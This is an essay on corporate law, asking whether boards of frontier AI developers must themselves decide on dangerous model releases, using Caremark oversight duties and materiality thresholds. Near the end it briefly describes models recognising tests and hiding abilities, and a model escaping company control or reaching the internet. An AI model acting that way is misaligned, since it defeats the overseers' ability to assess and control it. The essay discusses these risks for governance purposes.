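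Section 91(2) applies at an earlier stage, requiring the management board to set up a monitoring system to identify developments that threaten the company's continued existence. A small chance of ruinous liability for thousands of deaths arguably qualifies. But a danger to the public counts only if it could also threaten the company's survival. The section also doesn't specify who must decide once the system has identified the danger.

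In Germany, the management board must report to the supervisory board on the business at least quarterly and tell its chair about other important events, so the supervisory board should at least hear about an important decision about catastrophic AI risk. In *Urteil II ZR 78/24* (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a chair who had supervised an apparently dormant insurance broker by asking its manager, when they met by chance in the street or at the baker's, whether everything was all right. The manager said yes, but the company had started dealing in land, which its articles did not allow, and could not deliver two properties it had sold. The court held that a supervisory board must insist on proper reports, even from an inactive company, and must make its own enquiries if the reports seem unclear or incomplete. It sent the case back to a lower court to determine whether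 the chair's failure had caused the loss.

German criminal law requires more of managers whose product is already injuring people. The defendants in the Bundesgerichtshof's *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990) ran companies that made and sold leather sprays. From late 1980, users reported coughing, fever and difficulty breathing, and doctors regularly found fluid in their lungs. At a special meeting on 12 May 1981, the chief chemist told the manufacturer's managing directors that tests had found no sign that the sprays were toxic. The directors agreed to consider a recall only if further tests revealed a real defect or a demonstrable risk to consumers. They began a recall in September 1983, after federal health authorities intervened. The convictions covered 38 injuries that followed the meeting, although nobody ever identified the substance responsible.

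The court upheld the convictions of four managing directors and acquitted the chemist. It held that if managing directors must decide jointly on a recall, each must do everything possible and reasonable to bring that decision about. A director who fails to do so is criminally liable even if the others would have blocked the recall anyway. The ruling suggests that once reports of injuries arrive, the whole top management must decide whether to withdraw any model the company still controls. However, the case concerned private limited companies, and the ruling does not require a supervisory board to decide anything. It also would not make it a crime to take a one-in-a-thousand risk.

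A transaction made without a consent that the list requires normally still binds the company, because outsiders may rely on the management board's authority. The managers responsible may have to pay damages, but the Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that they can defend themselves by proving that the supervisory board would have consented if asked. The court also held that the chair's approval cannot replace the approval of the full supervisory board.

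### The United Kingdom: supervision and a schedule

British company law has no general list of business decisions that directors must make themselves. The standard articles put the directors in charge of the business and let them delegate any of their powers under the articles on whatever terms they think fit. Courts have focused on what directors must do after they delegate.

The best-known case is *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999). Barings was a London merchant bank that collapsed in February 1995, after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million in unauthorised deals. Leeson made the trades and controlled the office that recorded them, while the bank's London office sent large sums to Singapore without establishing what they were for. At the government's request, the High Court disqualified three former directors.

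The judge, Jonathan Parker, held that directors have a continuing duty to know and understand enough about the company's business to do their job. They may delegate functions and trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but they must continue to supervise. How closely they must supervise depends on the facts, including each director's role in the company. According to Blycha and colleagues, the penalty for directors whose conduct makes them unfit to manage a company is disqualification for two to 15 years.

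*Barings* concerns the responsibility directors retain after they delegate, so it would not require the board to decide on the release itself. It would mainly affect directors who did not understand what their company was releasing. They could not defend themselves by saying they had left AI to the experts, just as the Barings directors could not say they had left the Singapore business to Leeson.

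A British company's reserved decisions come mostly from a schedule of matters reserved for the board. The Cadbury Committee, which wrote Britain's first corporate governance code in 1992, recommended that every board adopt a formal schedule to keep direction and control of the company. A typical schedule covers strategy, the annual budget, acquisitions, changes in capital, and contracts above a set sum. The contract threshold would not cover the release, and whether the release counts as "strategy" is debatable. To remove the doubt, the board could add a line reserving the publication of weights regardless of cost. It could also delete that line later, because it normally adopts the schedule by its own resolution.

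A chief executive who ignores the schedule may face dismissal or a claim by the company, but outsiders who dealt with the company in good faith can usually enforce what was agreed. Managers may also have a duty to report a serious risk to the board even if no schedule mentions it. Blycha and colleagues cite *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), a case from Australia, whose company law has English roots. The Federal Court found that two senior executives of The Star Entertainment Group, a casino company, had breached their duty of care, partly by failing to inform the board of risks or escalate them properly. It dismissed the claims against the non-executive directors.

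### Which rules catch the release

| System | What is reserved | List, sum or judgement | What the board may delegate | Decision made at the wrong level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, conventional board | "Important" business decisions | Examples plus judgement; the sum weighs heavily for assets | Business that is not important | Valid unless the other party knew, or should have known, of the missing vote; directors may owe damages |
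| Japan, committee structures | Basic policy, internal controls and other listed matters | Mainly a list | Most business decisions, including important ones | For listed matters, much as above |
| Switzerland | Overall management, organisation, supervision and other duties | List of functions, some of them broad | Day-to-day management | Usually binds the company; directors lose the defence of careful delegation |
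| Germany | Types of transaction that need the supervisory board's consent | The company's own list; 1.5% of assets for related-party deals | Everything else stays with the management board | Usually binds the company; managers may owe damages |
| United Kingdom | Whatever the company's schedule names | The company's own list, often with sums | Anything, subject to supervision | Usually binds the company; managers answer to it |

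The release would be certain to go to outside directors only if the company had named it in a German consent list or a British schedule. Both list types of decision, so the release's low cost would not matter, but neither country requires a company to include releases. If the company has not named the release, the rule for conventional Japanese boards is the most likely to cover it. The Swiss list would put the company's rules on releases before the directors, but probably not the release itself.

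Japan's advantage is weaker in practice because a decision reaches the board only if somebody judges it important, and the first person to judge is usually the manager who wants to go ahead. The tea-share case took four years to reach a Supreme Court ruling, which did not settle whether the board should have voted. An AI company could reduce this problem by naming the most dangerous types of release in its schedule and adding a Japanese-style clause for other important decisions. It would also need to let someone other than the chief executive, such as the head of safety, decide when that clause applies.

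The rules on decisions made at the wrong level would add little protection, because they mostly determine whether the company must honour a deal with a particular buyer or lender. People who download a model's weights need nothing further from the company.

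## The duty to oversee risk

The directors of a Delaware company owe a duty of oversight even if the company reserves no decisions for its board. They must try in good faith to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to them, and they must respond to the warnings it gives. They can't hand this duty to managers, because its purpose is to let directors supervise managers. If the duty covers catastrophic AI risk, the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic need a way to learn about dangerous models, whatever their charters and safety policies provide, though this would not necessarily require them to decide anything.

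### From Caremark to Stone

The duty takes its name from Caremark International, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees. Federal law forbade it to pay doctors for referring patients whose care the government funded, and prosecutors alleged that some of its research grants and consulting fees were disguised referral payments. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and the affair cost it about $250 million. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff.

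In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996), who had decided *Grimes* a year earlier, had only to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair, but he also restated the law. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Allen read this to mean that directors may assume their employees are honest, but still need timely information to supervise the company under section 141. Federal sentencing guidelines had also given companies a strong reason to look for crimes by their own staff, since they reduced the penalties for companies that did.

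Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system. They use their business judgement to decide how detailed it should be, and no system will catch everything. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the lack of good faith that liability requires. Caremark's directors had auditors, an ethics handbook and lawyers' advice that the contracts were legal, and Allen called the claims against them extremely weak. The directors paid nothing in the settlement, but the company promised a compliance committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year.

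The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), after a bank had paid $50 million in fines because employees broke rules against money laundering. Miller (2010), in *The Board's Duty to Monitor Risk After Citigroup*, sets out the two ways in which, under *Stone*, directors can breach it:

- they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls;
- they set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so keep themselves from learning of problems that need their attention.

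In both situations, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. Stockholders usually try to prove a conscious failure to monitor by pointing to red flags that the directors ignored. The bank's directors had put considerable resources into compliance, so the claim against them failed.

### Bad faith and the limits of charter clauses

Delaware allows a charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, and such clauses are very common. But a charter cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law. *Stone* classed a failure of oversight as disloyalty, on the reasoning that directors who know they are neglecting their duties are not acting in good faith. The usual clause therefore does not protect them.

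In exchange, stockholders must meet a much higher burden of proof. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), a ruling on the software company SolarWinds, repeats three forms of bad faith from an earlier case about Disney. Directors act in bad faith if they pursue some purpose other than the company's interests, intend to break the law, or intentionally fail to act when they know they have a duty to.

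Suppose the directors of an AI company spend an hour on a safety report, misread it badly and let a dangerous release go ahead. A charter clause would protect them even if they were grossly careless, but not if they had told the safety team to stop sending reports because a bad result might delay the launch.

### What the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing lacked

For two decades, directors rarely had to worry about the duty. That changed with a case about Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers.

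*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) recounts a stockholder's allegations about Blue Bell. Inspectors had found problems at the company's plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into ice-cream cartons. Tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers received these results. The minutes of the board's 2014 meetings note that an outside sanitation audit "went well" but do not mention the positive tests. The board met on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials had told the company of positive tests, and did not discuss listeria. It first discussed listeria on 25 February, two days after a limited recall, and then left the response to managers.

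The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety controls and that the stockholder was only complaining that they had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed because managers ran those controls. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that Blue Bell was subject to food-safety regulation, gave its staff manuals and commissioned audits, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Strine answered that managers probably mention operations at every board meeting of every company, so the duty would be meaningless if such briefings satisfied it. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort of their own to stay informed about it.

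The court was ruling on whether the case could continue, so it assumed that the stockholder's allegations were true. The Court of Chancery did the same in its 2021 ruling on Boeing, which followed two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, writes that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports, and failed to act after the 2018 crash. The stockholders could therefore pursue both kinds of claim: that the board had no oversight system and that the directors had ignored a red flag. According to JD Supra, the court also wrote that the board had "publicly lied" about how it monitored the aircraft's safety. The case ended in a $237.5 million settlement.

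Boeing then expanded safety reporting to its board, and on 13 August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed the next lawsuit against its directors. Stockholders had sued after a door plug blew out of a 737 at about 15,000 feet on 5 January 2024 because workers had removed its bolts for a repair and not put them back. They alleged that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags, including reports about suppliers, inexperienced workers and weak quality control. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), a law-firm summary, the stockholders' own complaint contained 95 pages describing routine reports to the board and its committees. A red flag supports such a claim only if the need to act is so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.

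The two Boeing rulings show that the duty has little to do with results. The lawsuit failed because the board had a reporting system, even though that system did not get the bolts put back.

### Officers

A reporting system works only if managers use it to report bad news. In its 2023 *McDonald's* ruling, the Court of Chancery held that officers too owe a duty of oversight, within their own areas of responsibility. The case concerned the company's head of human resources, who had lost the job amid allegations of sexual misconduct. According to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, officers must make a good-faith effort to set up information systems in their own areas and report red flags to the board.

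A 2025 case about Teligent, a bankrupt drug company, shows how an officer's duty to oversee risk depends on the officer's job. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* reports on claims that Teligent had failed to oversee compliance with drug regulations. The court let the claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer proceed, because compliance was part of their jobs and they had allegedly kept known problems from the board. It dismissed the claim against the finance chief, whose job did not include drug regulation. By the same reasoning, an AI company's head of safety would risk liability for deliberately withholding an alarming test result, but its finance chief probably would not.

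Chief executives have the widest area to oversee. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss claims that directors and officers of eXp World Holdings had failed to respond in good faith to reports of sexual assault. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* says the complaint also accused the chief executive of knowingly concealing such reports. An AI company's chief executive who hid evidence of a dangerous model from the directors could face a similar claim, and the directors would have a good defence.

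### The argument that the duty covers catastrophic AI risk

Lawyers who want to apply these cases to the developers of the most capable models can argue as follows:

1. Catastrophic risk is mission-critical for a company that builds such models.
2. A board must have its own system for reporting a mission-critical risk.
3. A board that leaves the risk wholly to managers has no such system.
4. Such a board therefore breaches its duty of oversight.

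No Delaware court has said exactly what makes a risk mission-critical, but the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* sorts the cases into groups. Some involve laws central to a company's only business, as with the ice cream maker Blue Bell or an aircraft manufacturer. Others involve laws central to one of a company's several businesses, as when the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen faced a claim over a subsidiary that illegally repackaged cancer drugs. OpenAI and Anthropic look like Blue Bell because they mainly sell access to their models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, looks more like AmerisourceBergen, so its variety of products would not necessarily protect its directors from a similar claim.

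Blue Bell's ice cream could kill its own customers, who would stop buying it if they thought it was unsafe. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a weapon, however, most of the victims would be strangers to the developer, and its customers might still find the model useful. The Stanford post, which argues that boards must oversee AI systems that improve themselves, concedes that *Marchand* concerned immediate physical danger in a regulated industry and that Delaware courts have not automatically extended it to software. Still, a developer that publishes a policy on how its models might kill thousands of people would have trouble persuading a judge that the risk is peripheral, so a court would probably accept that catastrophic risk is mission-critical.

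It would also accept that the board needs its own reporting system, as *Marchand* held. But the directors choose the system, and it can be modest. Strine wrote that plaintiffs usually lose if there is a relevant committee, a regular protocol for reports to the board, or some use of outside monitors or auditors. Meson calls the standard procedural, which means directors must make a good-faith effort to supervise the company's use of AI but need not know how a language model produces its answers.

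There is good support for the claim that leaving everything to managers amounts to having no system. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019), a law firm's note on *Marchand*, says that a board may breach its duties simply by delegating compliance entirely to management. In the Teligent case, the court held that a system is inadequate if managers decide whether and when to report. However, the court applied an easier test than usual because the bankrupt company's own representative brought the claim.

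A stockholder's claim that the board failed to oversee catastrophic AI risk is hard to prove, because few boards leave that risk wholly to managers. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, gave oversight to a board committee. Where such a committee exists, the stockholder would have to show that it was a sham, perhaps because it never met.

The argument also leaves out bad faith. The judge in the SolarWinds case read *Marchand* to require that an oversight system be missing because the directors acted in bad faith. Directors who sincerely thought their general risk committee had AI covered would have a defence. The conclusion therefore holds only for directors who knew they had to watch for catastrophic risk and chose not to. Directors of a leading AI developer would struggle to claim they were unaware of that risk, because their own companies have published warnings about it for years.

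### Legal risk and business risk

Even a board with no system for overseeing risk might escape liability, because nearly all successful cases have involved a company that broke the law. Food safety and aircraft safety are heavily regulated. Delaware courts call binding statutes and regulations "positive law" and treat compliance with them differently from business risk, the chance that a lawful decision turns out badly.

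The leading case on business risk concerned Citigroup, which lost billions of dollars when the subprime mortgage market collapsed. Stockholders accused the directors of failing to monitor the bank's exposure. Chancellor Chandler dismissed the claim in 2009, writing that the duty of oversight does not make directors personally liable for "failure to predict the future". To hold them liable, a court would have to judge in hindsight how much risk the bank should have taken, which the business judgment rule exists to prevent.

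Some scholars read the ruling as a complete bar on claims about business risk. Miller thinks it only makes them very hard to win, because Chandler also wrote that a plaintiff might succeed "under some set of facts" and then applied the ordinary test to Citigroup's directors. But Miller warns that making directors liable for excessive risk-taking would effectively repeal the business judgment rule.

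The justification for that rule fits catastrophic risk badly. In *Caremark*, Allen argued that companies are useful partly because investors who spread their money over many of them can afford bold ventures that sometimes fail. If directors had to pay for every failure, they would become too timid. But diversification does not protect people killed by a misused AI model, and most of them never agreed to bear the risk. One could therefore argue that courts should treat a risk of mass death differently from a risk of bad loans. This argument is reasonable, but no Delaware court has adopted it, and directors owe the duty to the corporation and its stockholders.

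SolarWinds is the closest precedent for an AI company. It sold software for managing computer networks, and Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Department of Homeland Security, and the share price fell by almost 40%. For a time, the company had used "solarwinds123" as a password. The full board did not discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock-market listing and the discovery of the attack. One of its committees heard a briefing in February 2019 but never reported back to the board, and a follow-up planned for January 2020 did not take place.

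The judge agreed that cybersecurity is mission-critical for such a company but still dismissed the case. Two genuine committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and one of them had discussed it. Their failure to tell the full board was careless but did not show bad faith. Nobody had told the directors about the password. SolarWinds had not broken any law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, had issued guidance on what companies should disclose about cybersecurity, but the guidance did not require any particular protection. The stock exchange's guide was not binding.

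The judge also doubted that a board is closely enough connected to a crime committed by outsiders. This matters for AI because several of the feared catastrophes involve outsiders, such as a terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen. A model that escaped the company's control would be a different case, since there would be no outside criminal. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (Valihura, 2023) for the reasons the lower court had given, SC Media (2023) reported.

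The lower court could still imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable for bad faith over a pure business risk. The Safra Center essay suggests that AI could create such a case. Liability is plausible for directors who knew a model could help kill thousands of people and refused to hear any more about it, but much less plausible for directors who listened and accepted the risk.

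### How far AI statutes change this

The best reply to the SolarWinds objection is that the law is starting to regulate catastrophic AI risk. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal obligation, and directors may not let the company break the law, even if the fine would be smaller than the profit. The Stanford post therefore advises companies' lawyers to present the safety of self-improving AI to the board as a compliance obligation rather than a business risk.

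This reply works well in two situations. If an AI company had a binding framework and its board had no way to learn whether managers followed it, the case would look much like Blue Bell's. If the head of safety told the directors that a planned release would breach the framework, and they knowingly let it go ahead, a stockholder would have about as strong a claim as the law allows. An outside criminal's involvement would be a weaker defence than it was for SolarWinds, because the company itself would have broken the law. The stockholder would still have to connect the breach to the harm, for example by showing that the company had skipped a safeguard that would probably have stopped the attacker.

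A weak framework constrains directors much less. A company might promise only to test its models and consider the results. If it did both and then released a model that contributed to a massacre, it would have kept its promise, and the decision to release would again be a business judgement. A company could also weaken an inconvenient framework before the release. As long as it followed the statute's rules for making changes, the directors could defend the new version as a lawful choice about risk.

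Statutes that only require disclosure add even less. A developer that failed to send a regulator a required report would have broken the law, but a court could say that this law, like the guidance in SolarWinds, governs what a company discloses and not how it protects people. Voluntary standards add the least. In a Delaware oversight claim, the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, would probably count for no more than the stock exchange's guide did. Meson describes the framework as "mandatory in effect" because regulators and customers use it as a benchmark, which may be true outside such claims.

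AI statutes therefore bring part of catastrophic risk within the duty of oversight. Directors must have some way of knowing whether the company keeps its binding safety promises, but the company largely decides how strict those promises are.

No Delaware court appears to have applied the duty to an AI developer by early December 2026. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that none had ruled on any oversight claim about AI risk. Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, by lawyers at Akerman, also found no final Delaware decision on failures of AI governance. Stockholders have sued Alphabet's directors in a federal court in California for ignoring red flags, but the complaint concerns copyright and biometric data, not mass casualties, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

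### Having a system and making the decision

If a court held that the duty covers catastrophic AI risk, the board would need a reporting system but would not have to vote on any release. In *Caremark*, Allen listed mergers, other major acts and fundamental changes in the business as decisions that the board itself must authorise. He developed the duty of oversight for all other decisions, because those made far below the board can also ruin a company. The duty is therefore based on the assumption that managers will make most decisions.

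A lawyer could argue that a model release belongs on Allen's list. If a company had always kept its models on its own servers, publishing the weights of its best model might count as a fundamental change in its business. That argument would be hard to make for an ordinary release, or for a company that already publishes weights.

The duty comes closest to requiring a decision when a warning reaches the directors. They must then respond in good faith, but they can choose how. They might delay the release, order more tests, or accept the chief executive's explanation if they honestly find it convincing. Strine criticised Blue Bell's directors for leaving the response to managers instead of holding emergency meetings. But the claim against the directors survived because they had no reporting system, not because they had failed to order a recall themselves.

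Directors cannot knowingly allow a release that would breach a legally binding framework. But the chief executive could cancel such a release without a board vote, so the duty would affect what the company does without requiring the board itself to make the decision.

The duty also does not ensure that directors learn of an irreversible decision before it is made. Strine gave quarterly or twice-yearly discussions as examples of a suitable schedule for food safety, and a board that discussed AI safety every quarter would almost certainly have the kind of oversight system the duty requires. But the chief executive could publish a model's weights a week after a meeting. If nothing had warned the directors beforehand, they could first hear of it at the next meeting without having breached their duty.

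## What counts as material when the harm could be catastrophic

The duty of oversight does not require directors to decide on a dangerous release, so a company that wants them to must write down which decisions need their vote. That usually means setting a materiality threshold, the level of importance above which a matter must go to the board. Lawyers and accountants have measured materiality for decades, but mostly by importance to investors, so their measures are unsuitable when third parties would suffer most of the harm.

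### How companies usually measure importance

The simplest threshold is a sum of money, or a percentage that allows for the size of the company. American accountants have long used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% is probably immaterial. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by the staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC, accepts the rule as a first step but objects to relying on it alone. A small error could still matter if, for example, it turned a loss into a profit or hid an unlawful transaction. The bulletin does not address events that matter to investors for non-financial reasons.

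The amount of money at stake is a poor measure of whether an event that may never happen is material. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988, available from FindLaw). During two years of merger talks with Combustion Engineering, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating, then accepted an offer. Stockholders who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure.

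The court refused to make any single fact decisive, because such a rule will cover either too much or too little. An uncertain event is material if a reasonable investor would think it significant. That depends on the event's probability and magnitude, balanced "in light of the totality of the company activity".

The court's test, which multiplies an event's probability by its magnitude, seems well suited to catastrophic risk, since a grave enough event can be material even if it is unlikely. But the court did not say how large the product must be. A commentary from New York University's law school, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, asks whether the answer is $1 million, $10 million or some other figure. It also warns that jurors who know an event happened may overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. And the court was thinking of someone deciding whether to trade shares,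 so the magnitude that counts is the size of the effect on the company.

### A catastrophe that looks like a small expense

The imaginary AI company from earlier has $50 billion in assets and no debts, and it wants to spend $200,000 on publishing a model's weights. All the figures here are invented. The release would win the company $80 million of business. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the weights contribute to an attack that kills 5,000 people and destroys $150 billion of property. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the total harm is $200 billion, and a worse attack might do ten times as much.

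A company cannot lose more than it has. If *p* is the probability of the attack, *H* the harm and *W* the company's wealth, its expected loss is at most *p* times the smaller of *H* and *W*.

| Measure | Attack causing $200 billion of harm | Attack causing $2 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the release | $200,000 (0.0004% of assets) | $200,000 (0.0004%) |
| Expected loss to the company | $50 million (0.1%) | $50 million (0.1%) |
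| Expected harm to everyone | $200 million (0.4%) | $2 billion (4%) |

The company's expected loss stops growing once the harm passes $50 billion, so outsiders bear three-quarters of the harm in the smaller attack and 97.5% in the larger one. A chief executive who considered only the stockholders' money would publish, because the $80 million gain exceeds the company's expected loss of $50 million. But when outsiders' losses are included, the expected harm from the smaller attack exceeds the gain by $120 million. Even the $50 million is a high estimate, because it assumes that the victims could prove the company responsible and collect everything it owns.

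Counting everyone's losses does not fully solve the problem. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $2 trillion loss is an expected loss of $2 billion, or 4% of the company's assets, which sounds like an ordinary business cost. If the company's schedule required the directors to vote on every item above $500 million, they would vote on a $600 million office building but not on the release if the likely attack was the smaller one, whichever of the three measures the schedule used.

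One could object that no sensible investor treats a small chance of total ruin the same as a $50 million expense. *Basic* does call for judgement rather than arithmetic, and somebody with all their savings in the company would want to know about the risk. A diversified investor can absorb the loss of one company, although an attack on the larger scale would hurt many of their other investments too.

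Insurance normally corrects part of this distortion. Insurers charge for the risk of having to pay victims, so a remote disaster becomes a yearly bill that managers notice. But in its October 2026 IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that the company may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. OpenAI had secured about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That would pay for 0.15% of the harm in the smaller imaginary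 attack.

Anthropic's own resources are far larger but still limited. It held about $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It had also committed to more than $600 billion of computing capacity, so the victims of a disaster might have to compete with its cloud suppliers for the money. American nuclear law has included a similar limit since 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can buy, even though the harm could exceed that amount.

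Requiring the board to vote on any decision that exposes the company to a loss nobody will insure would cover too much, because insurers are withdrawing from ordinary AI risks too. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. As these exclusions spread, the board would have to vote on decisions that risk a chatbot making billing mistakes as well as those that risk it helping someone build a bioweapon.

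### Four thresholds that do not depend on money

One alternative is to judge materiality by severity alone. A matter goes to the board if its worst plausible outcome is bad enough, even if that outcome is very unlikely. But companies disagree widely about what is bad enough. Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), uses "catastrophic risk" to refer to harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". That is far above California's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured.

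A severe harm should also have to be plausible to count as material, because people can imagine some way for almost any model to cause mass deaths. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires that a risk be plausible and severe, but also that it be measurable. That last condition could exclude serious dangers that nobody can measure yet. OpenAI partly addresses this by studying such dangers in a separate research category. A board's schedule of reserved decisions would need its own provision for them.

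Irreversibility is easier to apply because no one has to estimate a probability. On its own, though, this test would send the board every decision to release a harmless model's weights, and it could miss a dangerous model released only on the company's own servers. It works better combined with a test of severity.

Most frontier developers use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes these as a proxy for risk, used in place of the likelihood and severity of harm. The proxy can mislead because the same model poses a different risk in a sealed laboratory with five users than on a public website. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) therefore argues for thresholds that combine several elements and rest on measurable probabilities and harms. These would be an improvement if anyone could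 estimate the probabilities well. Companies have made little progress toward them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that companies' threshold definitions were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

A board could also vote on any loosening of an existing safeguard. It would only have to compare the old rule with the new one, not estimate the absolute danger. But this test wouldn't cover a company that put a much more dangerous model behind the same safeguards. The test also has to be limited to safeguards named in the safety framework, because engineers constantly adjust filters, often because they block harmless questions.

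### Hard cases

Suppose each new model scores 8% higher than the last on some measure of danger, and the board must vote on any rise of more than 20%. If the company compares each model only with the one before it, the board never votes, even though five releases add up to a rise of 47%. Comparing each model with the last one the directors examined would trigger a vote at the third release, when the rise reaches 26%. The SEC staff similarly required companies to consider accounting errors both separately and together.

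Anthropic's framework promises a new published analysis when a public model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. But an analysis in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, counts as public analysis, so a developer that analyses those risks in a card for every release moves the baseline each time. Comparisons with competitors are even less stable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers who measure their risk against one another's could weaken their standards together.

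Sometimes the measurement of risk is in dispute. Anthropic admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its announcement of an earlier revision of the policy, that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. A laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

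A more precise threshold can still leave room for dispute. One of Anthropic's signs that AI has automated AI research is a doubling in the rate of progress. In the company's example, the normal yearly gain is ninefold and the doubled rate is about 81-fold. But the doubling counts only if automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, could plausibly explain much of it, and reasonable people could argue about that for months.

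A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or hide an ability. Anthropic's prospectus calls such awareness "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. This undermines capability thresholds most, since a low score could mean that the model is weak or that it is hiding an ability. Irreversibility and loosened safeguards are more reliable tests of materiality, because they depend on what the company does. A sensible schedule would give no weight to a reassuring result if the model probably recognised the test.

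Some decisions cannot wait for a board meeting. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (Nairametrics, *OpenAI flags critical cybersecurity risk in AI model*, 2026). It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By November, the company had a system that automatically halts training if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet, and another that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026, in Japanese).

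A board cannot vote in 35 seconds, but it rarely needs to, because a restart can usually wait. Managers and software can therefore have full authority to stop a model, while only the board can decide to restart it. This arrangement fails when stopping the model is dangerous, for instance because hospitals or network defenders rely on it. For such cases, a company could keep two directors on call with the powers of a committee.

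### Who decides whether a decision is above the line

As with Japan's rule on important business, someone has to judge whether each case is above the threshold, and that person in effect controls the decision. If the chief executive makes the judgement, a rule that the board must approve such cases applies only when the chief executive thinks it does. This is the main difficulty with every threshold, and better wording cannot remove it.

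Under Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve an argument from marginal risk only if it "plays a major role" in the decision. The framework does not specify who judges whether the role is major, but it makes the officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If that includes judging whether the role is major, the officer could help decide both that a release is acceptable and that the directors need not vote on it. The directors receive the assessment promptly after the executives approve it, so they could still object, though possibly too late.

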